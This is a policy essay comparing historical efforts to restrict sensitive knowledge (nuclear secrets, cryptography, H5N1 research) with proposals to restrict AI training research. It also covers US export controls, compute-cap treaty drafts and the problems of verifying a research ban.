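
Physicists began nuclear secrecy themselves. In early 1939, soon after the discovery of fission, Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing results that could help someone build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published its measurements that spring. The idea succeeded in 1940, when the American physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee, which held many of them back until after the war. The committee had no legal power, but the field was small and most physicists in it feared a German bomb.

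One of the withheld results was that very pure graphite could slow the neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many of them. German physicists tested less pure graphite, thought it unsuitable and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much withholding this result mattered, since some German scientists suspected impurities and officials worried about the cost of purer graphite. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried papers on fission, inferred that the Allies were probably working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

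Congress gave nuclear secrecy legal force in 1946 with the Atomic Energy Act. The 1954 version defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing the material for them, or on using that material for energy, unless the government has declassified it. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, explained that this was unusual because the government did not have to show that it had ever classified the information or that anyone had leaked it. A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home from public sources would create restricted data. No American law automatically restricts AI research in this way.

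The Act came too late to stop Soviet spies, who had passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to Moscow, according to the essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Two of them separately supplied the implosion design, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it can sustain a chain reaction. Others supplied methods for separating uranium isotopes and plans of the Oak Ridge plant. The American government also published a good deal in its official history, the Smyth Report, which came out five days after the bombing of Hiroshima. Soviet engineers used it as a checklist and a textbook.

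Spies made up less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's staff, though a disproportionate number held senior positions. At a rate of 0.1%, a fifth of what Dean assumed for AI companies, a company where 2,000 people knew recent secrets would still have about an 86% chance of employing at least one spy.

The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of the American plutonium bomb. The historian David Holloway wrote that the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which means spying saved two to three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, questions whether it saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked the stolen data in case it was disinformation, though he accepts that the data removed a lot of uncertainty. The essay favors Holloway's estimate because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but calls his figure a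 subjective guess.

An AI developer could check a stolen training method much more easily. R1-Zero's final training run took about eight days, and a team could test the method on a smaller model in less time. Stealing a training method might therefore save a larger share of the work than stealing the bomb designs did. But quick experiments also help rivals find the method on their own, so it might not stay secret as long.

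Espionage also weakened a control on materials. The Western allies had tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore. The simplest bomb needs a lot of highly enriched uranium, which the Soviet Union could have produced from its lower-grade ore only slowly and at great expense. But that ore was good enough for making plutonium, and the stolen design showed how to build a plutonium bomb. Better training methods could similarly undermine limits on chips.

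### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the U.S. government used the Atomic Energy Act against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its writer, a freelancer named Howard Morland, said he had worked this out from unclassified sources. *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, lists the article's three key concepts as separate stages, compression and radiation coupling. The government argued that public facts could become restricted once someone put them together.

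Judge Robert Warren stopped publication with a preliminary injunction that March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), he accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, because building one also requires a large industrial base and skilled scientists. But he thought the article might give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". His example came from the late 1930s, when French physicists left a basic feature of the chain reaction out of their equations and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He also reasoned that a later court could correct a mistaken ban, while mistakenly allowing publication could lead to a nuclear war that nobody could undo.

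The injunction lasted about six months. Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc* describes how it ended. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Warren's opinion on the magazine's request to lift the injunction was secret, and the defendants could not read it. Another newspaper then printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a private citizen, that also disclosed the secret. The government dropped the case, an appeals court cancelled the injunction, and the article appeared in November.

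Five countries had hydrogen bombs at the time. Since then, only India and North Korea have claimed to have tested one, and experts dispute India's claim. Few countries therefore developed hydrogen bombs after publication, which suggests that materials, factories and skill were bigger obstacles than the three concepts.

### Tacit knowledge and the bomb

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing a nuclear bomb depends heavily on tacit knowledge. They argued that if weapons design stopped and the last designers retired without training successors, the world would partly "uninvent" the bomb, and a later team would have to reinvent much of it.

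They cited the Manhattan Project as evidence, recounting in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering that the physicists had underestimated. Later history also supports the argument. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain took from 1947 to 1952 to build its own bomb. In the 2000s, American weapons plants spent years relearning how to make a material code-named Fogbank, because they had kept few records and most of the people who had made it were gone.

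An American experiment, however, showed that newcomers could get through the design stage of a nuclear bomb without a mentor. From 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public information. Within about three years they had an implosion design that the laboratory's experts considered credible. Nobody built it, so the experiment does not refute the claim that building a bomb takes tacit knowledge.

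Others doubt that tacit knowledge was the main obstacle. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists what else a country needs, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money, a test site and institutions that can run a huge construction project. Without either material, a country cannot build a bomb, however experienced its designers are. Reinventing the bomb should also be easier than inventing it, because a new team knows that it works and has far better computers. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, alongside dismantling materials and institutions.

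AI developers rely on tacit knowledge too, but they can rebuild it faster. ByteDance's team needed about two months to make up for what DeepSeek's R1 paper left out. A bomb designer could not run dozens of full tests in that time. Research taste, the ability to tell which problems are worth working on, may take longer to acquire. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spies would find it hard to pass on.

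### Cryptography

Until the 1970s, governments did most serious research on codes, and they did it in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The RSA method followed in 1977. Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had found the basic idea by 1970 and a method equivalent to RSA in 1973. GCHQ kept both secret until 1997, but outsiders caught up within four to six years.

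The US National Security Agency (NSA) worried about the new academic research on cryptography. In 1977, in a letter he described as personal, an NSA employee warned an engineering society that presenting papers on it at an international conference might break arms-export law. In 1978 the government issued secrecy orders on two patent applications, including one by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew the orders after protests.

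The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some authors took part, but the system worked only if everyone with a copy of a paper cooperated. In 1989 Xerox agreed to the NSA's request not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle, but a reviewer had already passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

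The State Department's export controls treated strong encryption software as a munition, so American companies generally sold products abroad with keys of only 40 bits. In 1997 a graduate student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Anyone who wanted stronger encryption could get Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP, which spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years but brought no charges. In 1995 MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, because export law did not restrict books.

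Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the distinction between books and software. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper and as source code. The department told him he needed a licence. After he sued in 1995, it conceded that the paper was exempt. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code was speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two to one. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before they decided. The case therefore set no binding precedent in the appeals court, although another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that source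 code was protected speech.

These controls did little to stop people from learning cryptography, but they weakened commercial products, and some of the damage lasted. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the short keys of the 1990s, which attackers could exploit.

Cryptography resembles AI training methods in that a valuable idea can fit in a few pages, many companies want it, and academics can develop it independently. But encryption runs on any computer, while training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips. Academic cryptographers wanted to publish and software companies wanted to sell strong encryption abroad, so both fought government restrictions, whereas frontier AI developers already keep many of their own methods secret.

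### The H5N1 experiments

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The groups submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the mutations and methods that would let others repeat the work.

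The board had no power to enforce this, but the journals agreed to wait. The American government had paid for much of the research and had a say in the outcome. Flu researchers also paused similar experiments in January 2012. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

The compromise failed because nobody found a workable way to give the missing details only to people who needed them. Public health laboratories in Asia wanted to know which mutations to look for in wild birds. American officials also found that details left out of a published paper might fall under export controls, which would make them harder to share abroad. Fouchier had already described the results at a conference in Malta, so some of the information was public. In March the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.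 Both papers had appeared in full by late June.

The Dutch government went further. It treated sending the revised manuscript to *Science* as an export and required Fouchier to get a licence first. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds.

The H5N1 researchers needed journals and public funders, which gave officials some influence over them, but a frontier AI developer can pay for its own research and announce it on its own website. AI developers would face the same problem in sharing details selectively. A company that wanted outside safety researchers to examine a dangerous training method without letting rivals copy it would need a list of trusted recipients and some way to stop them passing it on.

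### Published and fundamental research in American law

The main protection for American scientists today grew out of a Cold War dispute over Soviet access to Western technology. In 1976 a Pentagon panel led by Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments argued that export controls should focus on design and manufacturing know-how rather than finished products. In 1982 the Defense Department had about 100 unclassified papers withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego. That same year, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that open scientific communication accounted for very little of the technology the Soviet Union was acquiring.

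President Reagan responded in 1985 with a directive, NSDD-189, that defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development (White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985)). According to *Controls on Sensitive Research*, the results were to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and the government was to use classification where national security required control. The *Physics Today* editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called the directive a milestone, but the article *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned of a loophole, since the directive allows other restrictions where a statute provides for them. The directive also covers only federally funded research, so it would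 not protect most work at a company like OpenAI.

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, give companies more protection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), they do not cover unclassified technology that is freely available to the public. They also do not cover a manuscript or algorithm that an author sends to journal reviewers or the organisers of an open conference, including foreign ones, provided the author intends it to become public if accepted. A separate exclusion covers fundamental research. However, the regulations can apply to a result that a company decides to keep proprietary.

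US export controls can restrict conversations inside the United States. The law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This is called a deemed export. If a company needed a licence to send a secret design to China, it would also need one to explain the design to a Chinese engineer in San Francisco. The rule does not apply to green-card holders.

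### What the rules control for AI

The United States controls AI mainly through controls on chips. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended these controls to computing that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. Previously the bureau did not treat remote computing as an export, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

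The rule's threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. If the methods available to a Chinese company improved threefold a year, then in three years it could do with 760 chips what takes about 20,000 today. The bureau lists "algorithmic theft" among the threats that justify the rule, but the rule restricts hardware and related software and technology, not training methods.

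The same rule abolished the only entry on the control list written for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security had created the entry, 4E091, in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, but never enforced it. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, so the entry would not have covered them. The National Law Review noted that it also exempted published open-weight models. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

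The government can still act without a list entry. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, it shut the models off for everyone. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the department withdrew the letter after Anthropic added safeguards.

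Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that the letter was lawful as applied to ordinary users. A user who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights, architecture or code, so it is unclear what technology Anthropic has released. The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's capabilities. But under the regulations, giving a compiled program to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code. The argument is weaker for an employee who handles the weights directly, because the weights are the technology.

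The department could probably send a similar letter about a secret training recipe. A frontier developer might then have to keep the recipe from many of its own researchers until it got licences for them. No such letter about training methods has become public.

### Whether the government could stop a paper

Under the current regulations, the Commerce Department could not lawfully block publication of an ordinary paper on a better reinforcement learning method once a researcher had submitted it to NeurIPS. The exclusion for published information protects the manuscript as soon as the author submits it with the intention of publishing, and a licence letter can cover only what the regulations already cover.

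The government has a few other ways to keep research secret. It can classify information that it owns, produces or controls, make secrecy a condition of funding, and issue a secrecy order when an inventor applies for a patent. None of these would prevent publication by a researcher who uses private money and does not want a patent.

The exclusion is a regulation, so officials can rewrite it. They have already made exceptions to it for some published encryption software and for files that let a machine produce a gun. If they added one for AI training methods, a legal challenge would depend on the First Amendment. Courts start with a strong presumption against prior restraint, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A paper written in English is plainly speech, although Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment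 Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are.

Warren's ruling is the government's best precedent, but a weak one. It was a preliminary order by a single trial judge, and an appeals court later cancelled it. Warren also relied on a statute that specifically prohibits communicating nuclear weapons data, and on the danger of thermonuclear war. A government that wanted to suppress an AI paper would probably need a new law from Congress and convincing evidence that the paper's method could cause a catastrophe. A treaty banning some kinds of AI research would face the same constitutional limit in American courts.

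### Testing the pattern

These cases suggest that governments can more easily restrict knowledge that few people understand and that requires scarce materials to use than knowledge that is commercially useful or already public. The gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium for power stations and bombs, is a useful test because it was both commercially valuable and hard to build. In 1960 the United States persuaded several European governments to classify centrifuge research. But in the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch contractor, took the designs to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

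| Knowledge | Scarce materials? | Commercial value | Did most people who had it want secrecy? | How long restriction held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium bomb design | Yes | Low | Yes | Spies obtained it before the first test |
| Hydrogen bomb concepts | Yes | Low | Yes | 28 years to publication, but other countries found them sooner |
| Gas centrifuge | Partly | High | Yes | About 15 years |
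| Academic cryptography | No | High | No | Hardly at all, except in products |
| H5N1 mutations | No | Low | No | About six months |

The plutonium design leaked almost at once, even though few people knew it and materials were hard to get. Nuclear weapons still spread slowly, largely because plutonium and enriched uranium were difficult to make. The Morland article is further evidence of this, since its publication had little visible effect. Where materials are scarce, a restriction on ideas may seem to work even if the scarcity is the main reason the technology spreads slowly.

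Commercial value does not reliably undermine secrecy either. Centrifuge companies kept a valuable technology secret for years because they had their own reasons to protect it. The H5N1 results had little commercial value, yet the restriction on them collapsed within months. In these five cases, a better predictor of whether secrecy lasted is whether the people who had the knowledge wanted to keep it secret. They mostly cooperated with restrictions on bomb and centrifuge research and mostly resisted those on cryptography and flu research. Even when most people cooperated, one disloyal insider could be enough to reveal the secret.

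The evidence that public knowledge is hard to restrict is more consistent, though Warren was right that scattered facts can be less useful than an assembled explanation. All of this evidence comes from a handful of cases that differ in many ways. It may also be biased, because historians cannot study secrets that were never revealed. They can count GCHQ's work on public-key cryptography as a successful secret only because GCHQ later disclosed it.

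AI training methods do not fit neatly into either group. They need scarce chips, as bombs need scarce material, but thousands of people work on them and much of the field is public. American frontier developers want to keep their best methods from rivals, so a government that required secrecy would often be asking for more of what they already do. It would have much less influence over a Chinese developer that chose to publish, as DeepSeek did with R1.

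## Treaty drafts and the case for restricting research

American law gives officials little power over a method that a Chinese company publishes, but an international agreement could bind developers in both countries. Two published drafts of such an agreement would cap the compute anyone may use to train a model. One would also restrict research, because a cap on compute becomes less effective as training methods improve.

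### How quickly a compute cap erodes

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training today and an agreement caps training at 10^24. Nobody can reach the capability legally until methods become 100 times as efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed after t years is 10^26 / g^t, which falls to the cap when:

t = log(100) / log(g)

At a threefold yearly gain, the cap lasts about 4.2 years. Mertens and colleagues estimate a 7.5-fold gain from shared progress, which gives a longer or shorter time depending on the period over which it is spread. Over the full 2.4 years of their sample, the gain is about 2.3-fold a year, and the cap lasts 5.5 years. But the midpoints of the periods they compared are only about 20 months apart. Over that span, the gain is 3.4-fold a year, and the cap lasts 3.8 years.

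| Yearly gain | Basis | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | Upper limit for gains in small training runs | 9.8 years |
| 2.3x | Shared progress, over the whole sample | 5.5 years |
| 3x | Common estimate for language models | 4.2 years |
| 3.4x | Shared progress, between midpoints | 3.8 years |

Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have suggested a far higher rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post MIRI published in December 2025. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities. At 60-fold a year, the cap would last 13 or 14 months.

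The calculation assumes gains carry over to small training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the historical gain came from methods that help more at larger scale, which is why the small-run rate in the table is so low. A run of 10^24 FLOP is much larger than their runs, so the right rate for a capped developer may be between 1.6 and 3.

The formula also assumes that research continues at its old pace under the cap, and that new methods reach whoever wants to build the dangerous model. It leaves out compute used after training. A model that reasons for longer before answering might reach the capability with less training, which would shorten all of these times.

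Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at a threefold gain per year. One more discovery of that size would reduce the 4.2 years to 2.4.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept that better methods weaken a compute threshold but think this may happen gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. They recommend using a threshold only as an initial filter, to pick out models that need closer examination. Barnett (2026), of MIRI, is more worried. *The Closing Window* lists continued progress in methods among the likely ways for governments to lose the ability to restrain AI, and warns that they may not be able to tell when they have lost it.

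### Lowering the cap every year

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed lowering the cap as training methods improve. Under this draft, countries would ban the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems trained with between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to follow rules on matters such as security, risk assessment and outside audits. Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, and an international agency would eventually adjust both thresholds. Miotti recognises that dangerous AI will take less compute over time, but none of the draft's 14 articles restricts research into methods.

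To keep up with a yearly tripling in training efficiency, governments would have to cut the compute cap by two-thirds every year. The cap would fall to 10^23 FLOP after about two years, 10^22 after four and 10^21 after six. A single Nvidia H100 chip could perform 10^21 operations in about 12 days, so inspectors would end up looking for individual chips.

Governments would also have to guess how far to lower the cap. If they judged progress from published methods, the cap would be too high for a company with better private ones. Because Miotti's draft bans possession as well as training, each cut could outlaw models that were legal the year before, unless governments exempted them.

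The advantage is that researchers could keep publishing, and nobody would have to decide which ideas were too dangerous to study.

### The MIRI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would restrict research as well as compute. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task), possibly for decades. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. Owners of chip clusters more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

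The cap is low partly because its designers expect training methods to improve before it takes effect. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* assumes a delay of one to two years. If training efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what takes 3 to 9 × 10^24 today. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so after two years a developer might be able to train a better model than R1 within the cap. MIRI describes the cap as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the methods available when the agreement begins, is not enough for superintelligence.

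Article VIII is meant to stop the erosion after that. It covers four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- methods for training a model on scattered chips outside monitored facilities, or for evading the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Officials would classify each project as either controlled or banned, and would monitor and review the controlled ones. Member countries could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research. Such a rule could have blocked DeepSeek's 2024 paper on GRPO and the code that ByteDance's team released with DAPO.

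Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities. People could keep using existing models. Officials could approve exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval, but the research ban has no minimum size, so an experiment that small could still be illegal as research.

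The line around applications would be difficult to draw. The transformer began as a design for machine translation, and a reviewer in 2017 might well have approved it as application-specific work. The agreement leaves such decisions to a Coalition Technical Body, whose research division would include a representative of every member country. The United States and China could each veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, its director could change the boundaries of restricted research immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

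Each member would also set up a national agency to explain the rules to researchers, punish violations and give people a secure way to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. For any training run above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would read all the code and allow only techniques on an approved list. An unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

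This code review would give methods a new way to spread. The technical body would have to share everything it received with the United States and China. Inspectors could not take files away, but they could remember a short method. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. They also accept that the United States would give up its lead in AI.

The rules for surprise inspections have a more serious weakness, because the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but every inspection requires consensus on an executive council whose only initial members are those two countries. If one blocked an inspection, the other would have to rely on its intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom the agreement offers protection and asylum.

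### Whether limits on compute would slow research anyway

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so limits on compute might slow research enough to make Article VIII unnecessary. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much compute past discoveries had needed.

The study lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier versions their developers built on. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

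Research can require fast hardware even when it uses few operations in total. The experiments in the transformer paper used eight chips and about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, 1/250 of what the MIRI agreement would allow in one training run without approval. Research on ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory needs among many chips, used a negligible number of operations but needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. A strict limit on hardware might have prevented that research, but a limit on total operations would not have.

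Barnett found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible under a strict cap of either eight H100s or the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 (roughly 10^21 FLOP). The MIRI agreement would let people own twice as many chips without monitoring, and its FLOP limit applies to each training run, whereas Barnett's applies to all of a project's experiments combined. The agreement's compute rules would therefore have prevented even fewer of these innovations.

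The compute needed to develop innovations is rising, however. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the number of operations used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold. The computing power that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so research teams were also spending more, not just benefiting from cheaper chips. If these trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Caps at that level might then slow research, though Barnett notes that they would still be a tenth to a hundredth of the compute used for frontier models in 2025.

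Some gaps in the data make caps look weaker than they would be. Papers usually leave out failed experiments, and the teams that first show a method works at large scale are often not the ones that invented it. Other gaps make caps look stronger. Researchers with less compute would presumably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner, so they could have managed with less than they used in the past. Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer.

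The catalogue covers only published work on pretraining, so it contains no evidence on secret methods or on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Hardware limits might have been a bigger obstacle to such reinforcement learning, since R1-Zero's final run used 512 chips and DeepSeek had made little progress with smaller models.

Even a large slowdown in research would only postpone the problem. If a cap halved the pace of progress, efficiency would take two years instead of one to triple, and a 10^24 cap would last 8.4 years instead of 4.2. That could be enough for an agreement meant to gain a few years, but not for a halt of several decades.

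### Detecting forbidden research

Large data centres are easier for inspectors to check than research is. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think governments could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They expect verification of some other AI activities to face technical and political barriers.

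*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to enforce or check a research ban, including interviews, search warrants, sting operations and automatic review of code. Five of them, including educating researchers about the rules, are not really verification. Some others are unreliable. For example, scientists have not established that polygraphs work as a screening tool, though Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation.

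Small experiments would be very hard to find. Scher knows of no method that could reliably locate every cluster of eight H100s. Inspectors would have a better chance of catching a secret group when it tried to use its discovery in a large training run. If the group rented a monitored data centre, the code review might reveal the new method, but a group with its own large, hidden data centre could avoid the review. Scher considers such sites the hardest problem.

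Some research needs no chips. A researcher could have worked out the main idea of GRPO with pen and paper, and no hardware inspection would have detected it, although a colleague might have reported it or investigators might have found the notes. An untested idea is less useful because many fail at scale, but a government could collect ideas during the halt and test them as soon as it left the agreement. According to MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, a departing country must give 12 months' notice, and the coalition may use that time to make sure the country cannot pursue superintelligence. The coalition could remove the country's chips, but the researchers there would keep what they had learned.

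The small number of experts would make enforcement easier. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 people credited on six developers' models. They estimate that leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and suggest that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with an enormous amount of compute. At the other extreme, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Scher thinks a reasonable overall estimate is that tens of thousands of people do work that might matter.

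Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people, but each would depend on the other to identify its researchers. Many of DeepSeek's researchers, for example, have never worked or studied outside China, so American officials would struggle to notice if a few of them stopped publishing and moved to a secret project.

Scher expects most researchers to obey a ban, and guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, efficiency would take ten years to triple and the 10^24 cap would last about 42 years. Scher calls the guess speculative, and progress might slow much less if a government secretly employed the best people. Scher has most confidence in intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find such projects. A reward scheme for whistleblowers could copy that of the US Securities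 and Exchange Commission, which offers informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Secret AI projects are limited by the small number of experts, but AI agents could remove that limit. A secret project now needs both skilled people and chips. If agents could do the research, it would need only chips. Agents are easy to copy, and the smaller ones run on consumer hardware. In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that existing AI did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to the creation of superintelligence. A year later OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which makes it easier to imagine agents discovering training methods too.

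Officials could monitor AI agents more closely than people, because reading an agent's prompts and outputs raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading an employee's messages. This works only on monitored chips, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The MIRI agreement would also let people keep using existing models. If some of those can already do AI research, that exemption would undermine Article VIII. Scher proposes letting chips run only approved models, but nobody can yet reliably prove that a model cannot do a particular kind of research.

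### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues agree with their critics that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that it is necessary to prevent superintelligence because AI would otherwise keep improving under a fixed compute cap. This argument depends on that goal. Somebody who only wanted to delay a dangerous capability by five years could accept a cap that became less effective over time and leave research unrestricted.

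Critics also worry about the concentration of power. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports preparing to restrain AI but warns that many international schemes would concentrate power, and that a badly designed one could give authoritarian governments an advantage. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers and the monitoring of training, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards, though their design gives two governments the final say.

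A research ban could also slow work on AI safety, because researchers learn how advanced models fail partly by training them. The agreement allows exceptions for safety evaluations, and its drafters argue that a long halt would give safety researchers more time. They doubt that more capable AI could solve the safety problem, since that AI might itself be unsafe.

Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act and the American export rules on cryptography as precedents for restricting research, but the cryptography rules did little to stop people from learning the subject. The researchers acknowledge that a precedent shows a measure is politically possible, not that it will work. In the United States, a ban on publishing would also face a First Amendment challenge, one of the litigation risks that MIRI examined in a September 2025 paper.

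The most immediate objection is that no government has shown any intention of signing such an agreement. Its drafters acknowledge this and suggest smaller steps first. The United States and China would begin by tracking chips and research at home and exchanging limited information, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits. Methods would keep improving in the meantime. If training efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP after two years of preparation would match a run nine times as large at the start. Negotiators would then have to choose a much lower cap or accept more capable models.

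## Models and arguments on whether restriction is desirable

Limits on research might make AI more dangerous, or leave people worse off in other ways, even if governments managed to enforce them. To study this, philosophers and economists have asked how competing developers would behave if they all knew the same methods. They disagree about whether sharing methods would make the race between developers more dangerous or remove the reason for it.

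### Shared methods and a closer race

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, wrote an early analysis of the question, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas, and considered its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that whoever controls such AI uses it for the common good.

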